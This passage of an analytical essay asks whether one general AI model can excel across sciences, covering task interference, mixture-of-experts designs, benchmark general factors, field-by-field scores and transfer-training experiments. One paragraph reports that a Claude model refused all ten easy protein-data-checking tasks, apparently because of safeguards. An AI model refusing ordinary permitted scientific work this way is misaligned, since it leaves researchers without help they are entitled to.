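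Multiplying a small step, parameter by parameter, by the step a task needs and adding the results shows how the small step affects that task. For proteins the sum is (−1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1, so the model gets worse, which is an example of negative transfer. For the weather it is (−1 × −2) + (1 × 1) = 3, so the model gets better.

The weather step is more than twice as long as the protein step, which is part of the trouble. If we shrink it to the same length, it becomes roughly (−0.89, 0.45), the sum of the two steps is (0.11, 0.45), and both tasks improve slightly. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a method called GradNorm, which balances tasks this way during training, but argues that such methods treat symptoms. The objection is fair, because if the two steps were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no rescaling could help both tasks at once.

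Extra parameters can reduce conflict between the tasks. Suppose the model had a third parameter, and the weather task could improve through a step of (0, 1, 2) instead. The protein step would become (1, 0, 0), and the sum of the two steps, (1, 1, 2), would improve both tasks.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, develop this idea mathematically for a mixture of simple prediction tasks. Each task depends on several features, and the value of learning a feature is its importance to the task multiplied by how often the task appears in training. They prove that the best model with room for N features keeps the N most valuable ones. Suppose a common field supplies 95% of the examples and a rare field 5%, and that in each field the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common field's first five features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and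 0.038, while the rare field's most valuable feature is worth 0.05. The best model therefore needs room for at least five features before it learns anything about the rare field.

Size also affects what a model retains during training. In a small model, updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. A larger model can learn the common tasks so well that they produce only weak updates, which leave what it learned about the rare task intact. Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters and mixing invented tasks into ordinary text at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with the updates the invented task needed, while in a model with a billion parameters the two were almost independent.

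A small science is a rare task for a general-purpose model, so these results give some reason to expect larger models to cover more of science. But the invented tasks were very simple, and leading models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues also suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be cheaper than enlarging the model. A developer could therefore make a model competent in a neglected field by adding data from that field, without relying on what the model learned from other fields.

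Making a model larger may reduce interference less reliably after pretraining. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that larger models had less interference when trained on conflicting pairs of languages. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, found worse interference in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Donors and Recipients* (2025), the rate of harm varied only mildly with size and was highest in medium-sized models. This matters for science because much of the recent progress in mathematics seems to come from reinforcement learning, where the evidence that size helps is weakest.

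### Mixtures of experts

Another way to reduce conflict is to give different inputs different parameters. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes a partial version that develops during training, in which a model's early and late layers often handle particular languages while its middle layers serve all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has the separation built in. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain how it works:

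1. Where an ordinary layer has one large block of parameters, a mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, called experts.
2. A router gives each expert a score for the current token and turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The few experts with the highest probabilities process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

Mixture-of-experts models may use only 2–15% of their parameters for any one token. If the router sends protein text and weather text to different experts, the steps (1, 0) and (−2, 1) never change the same expert's parameters, although the two subjects still share the rest of the model.

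Goldfeder and colleagues call this design a "technological acknowledgment" that uniform generality doesn't work. Their point would be strong if each expert specialised in one subject, such as physics or biology, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports finding domain-specific experts in ten models. Lasy and colleagues identified 20 text features that best predicted when a model would use each expert, then sorted them into about 50 topics. In the two models they studied, an expert's features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with one for a true specialist and about 17 for a random selection of features.

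Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, largely reconcile these findings by looking at individual neurons inside the experts. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most when the model processed text from a given domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The neurons that served only one domain clustered in certain experts, but those experts also handled other domains, so the models specialise internally without giving each subject its own expert.

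This evidence is consistent with the one-model claim, because one training run with one objective produced the specialised neurons, and together they make up one model that is competent in many subjects. Routing may even help explain that breadth. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the carry-over claim, since getting better at physics could not help with biology if the two used entirely separate parameters. The overlap that Zhou and colleagues found leaves room for shared skills, but they attribute part of it to types of token that appear in every domain. They compared chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, so we don't know how much two neighbouring sciences would share.

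### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He based this on 70 years of AI research. Chess researchers had spent years trying to capture how strong players think, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the insights researchers build into their systems tend to help at first but hold back progress later.

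Mark Chen thinks Sutton's bitter lesson favours one model for all tasks. He told The Economist that OpenAI is "bitter lesson-pilled", and he takes the lesson to mean that large, simple designs work better than designs with elaborate additions for specialised work. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept the lesson, but they distinguish knowing about a domain from specialising in it. They expect that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but they think such a system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

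Sutton's examples fit their reading better. Deep Blue played only chess, and the speech recognisers only recognised speech. AlphaZero, perhaps the purest example of the lesson, used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and shogi with almost no knowledge beyond the rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The bitter lesson by itself therefore supports the one-method claim. Chen's conclusion also requires that training a model on additional tasks improves its performance on the others, or at least does little harm.

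The history of language software since 2019 gives that assumption some support. Developers used to build separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions, and general-purpose language models have now replaced many of them. But those tasks had much in common, since they all required understanding text. Chen's bet looks strongest for the parts of science that researchers do in words, equations and code, and less safe for work on data such as protein coordinates or detector readings, about which a model can learn much less from text.

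### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues' main argument for specialisation, which doesn't depend on the bitter lesson, starts from the fact that any system has finite energy for learning. A system that uses this energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a system that can still improve at a task should improve more if it concentrates on that task than if it also has to cover unrelated ones. Training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but otherwise they compete for capacity and pull the parameters in different directions.

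Goldfeder and colleagues add two arguments for specialisation. Ecologists have found that generalist organisms carry traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Planning problems also become intractable in the worst case, so an agent that has to plan in arbitrary environments needs an enormous amount of computation that a specialist can avoid. They conclude that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is very unlikely to beat a protein specialist at predicting structures, unless it develops specialised parts inside.

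The argument works against a machine that can do literally everything, but the sciences are a finite list, and they don't divide the pretraining budget into separate shares. One run teaches a model language, mathematics and programming, which every field uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning this common material takes 80 units of training and that each of 20 sciences takes another 20. Twenty specialists trained from scratch would need 20 × 100 = 2,000 units, while one general model would need 80 + (20 × 20) = 480. If the sciences had nothing in common, the general model would lose this advantage, and negative transfer could make it worse than the specialists.

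Specialists can share training too, because a developer can pretrain one model and fine-tune a copy for each science. In this example, that would also take 480 units. This weakens the comparison with ecology, because an animal can't copy itself and give each copy different traits. It also makes the choice between general and specialised systems less stark, since a specialist may be a general model with some extra training. The argument about planning has the same weakness as the no free lunch theorem, because it concerns arbitrary environments and scientists don't work in those.

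The resource argument is stronger in post-training, where a company can't use the same computing time to reward correct proofs and to improve at chemistry. It is also strong for a task that a laboratory repeats millions of times, because a small specialised model would be far cheaper to run. The argument doesn't obviously explain AlphaFold's success. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 known protein structures, and more computing power would not have produced more of them. AlphaFold stood out because its design got a great deal out of limited data, which fits Ebtekar and colleagues' view that a specialist's advantage lies in the information its makers build in.

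### Arguments for many systems

Some writers expect advanced AI to consist of many systems, for reasons mostly unrelated to how neural networks learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything people wanted without any single agent able to do it all. Drexler thought people would prefer this arrangement because bounded services are easier to test and control, and he saw no task that required a unified agent.

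The best reply is that different services can run on the same model. Companies now sell coding assistants, research tools and customer-service agents that all use the same few language models with different instructions and software. Drexler could therefore be right about how people will use AI even if the one-model claim is true. His picture fits less well with research that needs several fields at once, because breaking that work into bounded tasks may require a person or system that already understands all of them.

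The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that intelligence is a single thing that engineers could discover. He argued against Yudkowsky in a long 2008 debate, and in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) he compared intelligence with "betterness". People can become better in thousands of ways, but nobody expects a general theory of betterness that would improve people in all those ways at once. Hanson thinks mental ability is similarly made up of a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge that people accumulate slowly. If so, an AI could excel at physics and still lack much of what biology needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single capacity also imply this.

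Language models are a counterexample, because training them to predict text gave them thousands of abilities that nobody designed one by one. Hanson may be right that ability has many parts but wrong about how hard they are to acquire, since one training run can supply a great many. He could answer that people created those parts separately over centuries and wrote them down, and the model only collected them. If so, a model would be weak wherever nobody has written down what it needs, as the cultural account of human science also implies.

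In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that even a very capable single model would be a poor way to pursue breakthroughs. They draw on philosophy of science and research on organisations to claim that diverse groups explore more hypotheses, are slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can let some members be careful while others take risks. Their best example is research on stomach ulcers. A single influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers dropped the idea. A few kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible.

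This could matter for AI. Suppose each of five agents has a 20% chance of overlooking the right hypothesis. All five will overlook it about once in 3,000 attempts if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Singer and Garzino Demo don't count a mixture of experts as a group, because its experts train together towards one objective and share the same blind spots. They have a similar objection to asking a model to criticise its own work.

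Singer and Garzino Demo concede, however, that one model can supply some of the diversity. Developers can add randomness to its answers, or instruct one copy to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Their case also relies partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about diverse groups outperforming groups of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial given its assumptions. Even if Singer and Garzino Demo are entirely right, the diversity they want differs from specialisation by field. Five general-purpose models from five companies, with different designs and training data, could form the kind of group they recommend, and each could still work in every science.

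## Whether test scores in different fields rise together

Companies usually release a new AI model with a table showing that it beats earlier models at mathematics, programming, science questions and much else. The table for Gemini 3 showed it ahead on 19 tests. These broad gains may occur because models have a single ability that they use in every field, which would support the carry-over claim. But scores would also rise together if developers worked on each field separately, and researchers mostly can't distinguish these cases with the statistics they apply to test scores.

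### Correlation and principal component analysis

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 in chemistry and 50, 30 and 70 in biology. The average is 50 in both subjects, so the models differ from it by −10, 0 and 10 in chemistry and by 0, −20 and 20 in biology. Multiplying these differences model by model and adding the results gives 200. The squared differences add up to 200 in chemistry and 800 in biology, so the correlation is 200/√(200 × 800) = 0.5. It would be 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lay on a rising straight line, and 0 if they had no linear relationship.

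Principal component analysis does something similar for many tests at once. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The next component captures as much as possible of what remains. When the first component accounts for much of the variation and gives every test a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human test scores in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically explains 40–60% of the variance in those scores.

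A simple case shows where such percentages come from. Take K tests, rescale each to have variance 1, and suppose every pair correlates at r. The first component then weights all the tests equally. The sum of the K scores has variance K + K(K − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. The method requires the squared weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√K and divides the variance by K, leaving 1 + (K − 1)r. Since the tests have a total variance of K, the first component explains this share of it:

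(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Four tests that correlate at 0.90 give a share of (1 + 2.7)/4, or about 92%, while four unrelated tests still give 25%. The share also depends on the number of tests. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 63% for four tests and 51% for forty, so percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are not directly comparable.

### The general factor in models' scores

In an early large study from 2024, now mainly of historical interest, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests. They found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in scores. As Krakauer recounts, they thought this factor reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, more than intelligence.

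Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests rank newer models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. (A methods note on the same page swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank in one category is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in another. But the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures can't show whether scores in chemistry and biology rise together.

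Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger set of scores, after filling in missing ones from the results of similar models. The first component explains about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. The second is much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, from models that are better at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

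Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He used four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
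| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The formula reproduces the first three shares. It gives 57% for the last period, which doesn't match the actual share because the correlations were unequal and the first component could give more weight to the tests that correlated more strongly with one another.

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering. But the 64% comes from only four models and four tests, which he acknowledges is too few for a significance test. On a set of five tests, including one of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. This comparison is somewhat better but still has only seven models in each period.

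A much larger analysis suggests that a general factor exists but does not fully explain models' scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six tests. One general factor plus a separate factor for each test did best overall. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, this structure correctly identified which was which about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors did equally well on that measure but fitted the correlations between tests less well. The study also found that making models larger could help on one test but be associated with worse performance on another.

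### Release dates, shared data and familiar tests

Two abilities can correlate strongly just because both improve with time. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a shared date effect, which is higher for newer models, and noise that is independent for each test. If the date effect has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, each score has variance 5. The covariance of the scores is 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Among models released on the same day, the correlation is zero. With four such tests, the first principal component would explain 85% of the variance, even though improving one ability would not improve the others.

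Epoch AI warns that its own data has this problem. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date by fitting a straight-line time trend to each test and analysing the remaining variation in scores. For 19 models on five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the adjusted scores still correlated at 0.71 on average. Release date is therefore only part of the explanation. But models released in the same month differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them, and a developer with more money can improve its model in every field.

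The same arithmetic shows how the share in Krakauer's table could have fallen even if ability stayed just as general. If a true general ability, again with variance 4, takes the place of the date effect, the correlation is 0.8. If a later group of models differs less in general ability, so that its variance is only 1, the correlation drops to 0.5. By late 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on several of these tests, which left little variation except noise.

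Shared training data is another common cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model trained on more of that text will score higher on both chemistry and history tests, even if learning one subject doesn't help with the other. Developers also know which tests customers and journalists look at. If they all train their models to do well on those tests, the scores will rise together, while skills that nobody tests may not improve.

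### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the **deep** world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the **contingent** world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Customers want all of these abilities, so developers pay to improve all of them, and test scores would look roughly the same as in the deep world.

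AlphaGo's narrowness resembles the contingent world, while language models' replacement of specialised language software resembles the deep one. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models excelled at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Anthropic's more recent work on Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't settle the question, because the company may have improved its models' mathematics by training them on mathematics.

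Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised data and on practice environments for particular industries. That spending would make less sense if improving one general ability were enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the training might carry over well to other fields and still be worth paying for.

A better test would measure something unusual that no developer had trained for, and check whether scores on it followed the general factor. They should in the deep world, but only weakly in the contingent world. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks developers haven't trained for. Researchers also tend to notice new tests on which leading models do badly, which makes the contingent world look more likely than it is. Training a model on one field and testing it on another is a more direct way to find out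 what causes scores to rise together.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor could arise without any general ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Suppose each test depends equally on ten independent skills, and any two tests have five in common. Every pair of tests will correlate at 0.5, and factor analysis will find a general factor. The sciences seem likely to fit this description, since they share some tools but not all. If so, improvement in one field would partly carry over to others. Better statistics would help in both genetics and astronomy, while learning to read a chemical spectrum would help mostly in chemistry.

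The explanations also imply different futures for small sciences. If the deep explanation is right, a field that no developer cares about would still benefit from progress in other fields. If the contingent explanation is right, developers could keep raising scores in every field they paid for, but progress in each would stop when the funding did. A field with few customers and little usable training data could then fall far behind.

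### Why a general factor can coexist with a jagged profile

The ADeLe Team, which has developed a different way to profile AI models, argues that factor analysis suits people much better than it suits AI. Human abilities have a stable structure, while the population of models changes every few months. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks, because it produces no variation between them. For example, if no current model could design a good experiment, no study of their scores would find a factor for designing experiments.

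Results also change with the choice of models and tests. A 2023 study led by Ryan Burnell found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one and Epoch found two. The ADeLe Team thinks the claim that models have one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with the claim that their abilities are jagged.

But the two claims are compatible, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 in chemistry and 4, 5 and 6 in biology. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the variation between models, yet all three are far worse at biology. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can coexist with a jagged profile, in which one model's scores vary widely across fields. Even a very strong general factor would not show whether a model that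 excels at physics is useful to a biologist.

The team's own method avoids this problem by defining 18 abilities in advance, including knowledge of different kinds of science, and rating how much of each ability a question demands. Researchers can then build a profile of each model by estimating the level of demand it can handle for each ability. Using GPT-4o's profile, they could distinguish a question it would get right from one it would get wrong about 85% of the time, even on tests not used to build the predictor. The published profiles cover 15 models that are now old, so they are of little use for judging today's leading models.

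### Scores by scientific discipline

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison across research areas. It tested eight models on 203 tasks in eight areas of the life sciences, including clinical genetics, gene-editing screens and protein stability. In some tasks the model had to spot problems in a dataset, in others it had to carry out an analysis without falling into a trap, and in others it had to propose a hypothesis from the evidence. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 78.1 out of 100.

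The analysis tasks show how unevenly each model performed. A larger standard deviation means that its scores differed more from one area to another.

| Model | Overall score | Average on analysis tasks | Standard deviation across areas, analysis tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.1 | 76.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8 | 78.9 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 14.5 |
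| GLM-5.3 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 28.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4 | 62.1 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 36.0 | 8.1 |

GLM-5.3 scored 100 on checking protein data and 3.5 on analysing gene-editing screens. These are the extremes among 192 scores, and they come from different kinds of task, but they show that an overall score of 70.5 can hide large differences in performance. The leading American models had more even scores. GPT-4.1, by far the oldest model in the group, had even scores because it did badly on almost everything.

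DISCERN also measures how consistently the models ranked across the eight areas. For the correctness of analyses, agreement was 0.39, where 1 means identical rankings. With eight areas, that corresponds to an average rank correlation of about (8 × 0.39 − 1)/7 = 0.30, far below Epoch's 0.68 between much broader categories. Some of the difference must come from comparing mostly recent and closely matched models on about a dozen tasks per area. Still, a model's performance in one branch of biology was a poor guide to its performance in another.

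Scores differed just as much within a single area. In statistical genetics, models averaged 77.4 when locating regions of the genome associated with a disease, but 32.8 when linking predicted gene activity to disease. A whole discipline may therefore be too broad a category to describe what a model can do. Huang and colleagues also tested models on two small sets of physics tasks, covering heat measurement and nuclear decay. Average scores for data checking and hypotheses were similar to those in the life sciences, but scores for analysis were lower.

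Some of the unevenness in scores across fields comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5 answered only 108 of the 181 data and analysis tasks and refused all ten that involved checking protein data, although those were fairly easy for other models. A protein scientist gets no help with those tasks either way, but the refusals seem to have come from safeguards more than from difficulty, so they aren't evidence that the model's ability failed to carry over to protein work.

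Models score higher on exam questions. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recent science olympiads, the international contests for school students, and provides human scores for comparison. The table converts some of its results to percentages.

| | Physics 2025 | Chemistry 2025 | Biology 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| Threshold for a gold medal | 78% | 61% | 78% |
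| GPT-5 | 73% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 61% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 75% | 94% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chemistry remains a bottleneck, and all three models scored lowest in it. Chemistry was also Gemini 3 Flash's weakest subject relative to the best human. But the model did better in chemistry than in physics relative to the gold-medal threshold, because the chemistry exam was hard for people too. Many of the models' chemistry errors involved molecular structures, spectra and drawings. A general weakness in handling diagrams and structures could therefore be mistaken for a weakness in chemistry.

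Olympiad medallists graded five models from 2025, and the models that did better in chemistry tended to do better in biology, with a correlation of 0.84. But five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99.

### Problems with comparing fields

A low score in one field can result from flaws in the test or its grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 100 questions from PHYBench, a physics test on which GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to score 26.5%. After up to five attempts, 56 questions still had no accepted answer. An audit attributed 40 of these failures to the grader, 13 to errors in the test and 3 to the model. With the faulty questions removed and the grading corrected, the score was 90.2%. Someone comparing the original score with a high chemistry score could have wrongly concluded that the model was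 bad at physics.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions, has similar problems. Its overall score depends heavily on mathematics, which makes up about 41% of the questions, compared with 11% for biology and medicine, 9% for physics and 7% for chemistry. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. If that is right, a model that answered all of those questions correctly might score only about 71% on them.

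The way researchers select questions can also hide differences between fields. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (December 2025) introduced FrontierScience, a test covering physics, chemistry and biology. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's models handled well. Humanity's Last Exam also filtered out questions that leading models could answer. If models are better at physics than at biology, this filtering removes more physics questions and makes the scores on the remaining questions look more alike.

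FrontierScience is more useful for comparing kinds of work than for comparing sciences. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on its olympiad-style questions but only 25% on its research problems, each of which would take a scientist at least three to five hours. The public set has 20 research problems per science. At a score of 25%, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is √(0.25 × 0.75/20), or nearly 10 percentage points, so only a very large gap between two sciences' scores would be good evidence of a real difference.

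### Whether the gaps between fields are shrinking

The gap between the best and worst olympiad subjects narrowed from 28 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap has to narrow once a model nears full marks in its best subject. Between the two models, lost marks fell by about half in biology, a third in chemistry and a fifth in physics. By this measure, biology, the strongest subject, improved the most, and chemistry fell further behind it.

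The gaps also depend on how researchers ask the questions. GPT-5.5 scored about 13 percentage points higher in physics than in chemistry when it answered a whole olympiad problem at once, and 29 points higher when it answered one part at a time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same change reduced the gap from 14 points to 6. Differences this large could easily hide a real trend from one generation of models to the next.

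DISCERN gave old and new models the same test, with tasks closer to research. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra, the average score on analysis tasks rose from 36.0 to 76.8, but the standard deviation across areas hardly changed, from 8.1 to 7.7. It fell from 11.4 to 5.5 on data checking, where Astra was closer to full marks. It also fell on hypotheses, but Astra proposed only one hypothesis in 20 eligible tasks and mostly earned partial credit for explaining why it didn't propose one. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the standard deviation on analysis tasks grew from 19.9 to 28.4. Newer models are clearly better in most areas of science that these tests cover, but there is little sign that their analytical ability is becoming more even across areas.

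## Training experiments: does learning one field help with others?

A researcher can train copies of one model on different material and then give them all the same tests. The copies share a release date, developer and pretraining, so these can't explain why one copy ends up better at chemistry than another. If a copy's chemistry score rises after training on mathematics alone, the extra training caused the rise, a conclusion that correlations between finished models can't support.

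A copy that scores higher after training may reason better, or it may only have learned to write answers in the form that the marking software accepts, or to stop choosing option D for every question. Careful researchers therefore train another copy, called a control, on material that looks the same but lacks the content they are studying. Suppose training on real mathematics raises the chemistry score by 4 points, and training on meaningless problems in the same format raises it by 3. Only the 1-point difference is evidence that the mathematics helped.

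### From protein structures to general reasoning

The best-controlled recent experiment is the protein-folding study that The Economist described, *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The team started from Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The team wrote a program that generated 12 questions about each of 1,000 protein structures, such as whether two amino acids far apart on the chain end up close together, or which of two lies nearer the protein's centre. The program calculated the answers from the atoms' coordinates.

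The team left the model's parameters unchanged and trained an adapter of about 43 million extra parameters. The model answered the questions from a protein's sequence, while a small decoder predicted a three-dimensional shape from the model's internal states. Training also penalised errors in that shape. The team then removed the decoder and everything else that handled proteins, kept the adapter, and tested the model on ten benchmarks totalling 76,725 questions. Its average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Three runs with different random seeds gained 3.19, 3.12 and 3.40 points, and the average gain was positive on all ten benchmarks.

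Three controls used the same kind of adapter and the same number of training steps. In the first, the correct answers came from a random shape that the model never saw, so they were consistent with each other but unrelated to the protein. The average rose by 0.92 points. In the second, the model learned to copy answers already printed in the question, and the average fell by 0.09 points. In the third, it learned answers that belonged to other proteins, and the average fell by 0.27 points.

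The controls trained only on answers, without the penalty on three-dimensional shapes, so the fairest comparison is with an adapter trained the same way on real answers. That adapter gained 3.22 points, about 2.3 more than the random-shapes control, but the advantage disappears on the four science benchmarks. The table gives gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Full method | Real answers only | Answers from random shapes |
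|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench (chemistry) | +0.73 | +0.33 | −0.12 |
| ChemBench4K (chemistry) | +4.37 | +2.99 | +2.37 |
| Lab-Bench (laboratory work) | +0.64 | +1.02 | +1.22 |
| SciBench (college science problems) | +1.03 | +1.32 | +2.36 |
| Average of these four | +1.69 | +1.42 | +1.46 |
| Average of the other six | +4.26 | +4.43 | +0.56 |

Training on real protein structures helped the model with spatial puzzles, graphs and mixed reasoning, but it helped with science no more than training on random shapes did. On SciBench, the full method raised the score by 1.03 points, while training with answers that belonged to other proteins raised it by 2.53 points. SciBench has only 692 questions, so the full method's gain is about seven extra correct answers.

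The test setup also limits what the results can show about science. The team switched off the model's extended reasoning and, on most of the text benchmarks, asked for a final answer without an explanation. Few people could solve college physics problems that way, and the original model solved fewer than 10% of those in SciBench. The experiment therefore measures how well the model answers quickly, whereas a scientist using it would let the model reason at length.

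Some of the spatial gains may come from changes in how the model picks an answer. On 80 questions about assembling cubes, the original model chose option D 79 times and scored 1.25%. The adapted model scored 50%, and this task accounted for more than half of the gain on its benchmark. Without that benchmark and the other one whose gain came mostly from a single task, the average gain is still 2.77 points. Liu and colleagues say it is unresolved whether their model gained reusable reasoning, used its existing abilities more reliably, or adapted to the answer format.

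Their data give another reason to doubt that knowledge of proteins caused the general gains. In separate runs, they varied the number of training proteins from 50 to 4,000. With 2,000 proteins, the model answered 54.6% of questions about new proteins correctly and gained 3.70 points on the general benchmarks. With 4,000, it averaged 41.8% on the protein questions, no better than random guessing, but still gained 3.02 points on the general benchmarks. Guessing would score about 43% on the protein questions, because nine of the twelve have two options, two have three and one has 32.

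The effect also depended on the model. Smaller Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 5.41 and 4.84 points. InternVL3.5-8B gained 1.53 points, but its language component is a Qwen model. Google's Gemma-4-12B gained 0.07 points, and its score fell in one of three runs.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers train models heavily on mathematics, so it matters whether the gains reach other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's solutions, after the team had removed those with wrong final answers. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

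| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

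Both methods raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 13 points or more. The set has only 198 questions, so the difference between the two methods is too small to mean much. Neither method changed scores on the healthcare exams much. A plausible reason is that many physics and chemistry questions require a chain of calculation, as mathematics does, while medical exams mostly test recall.

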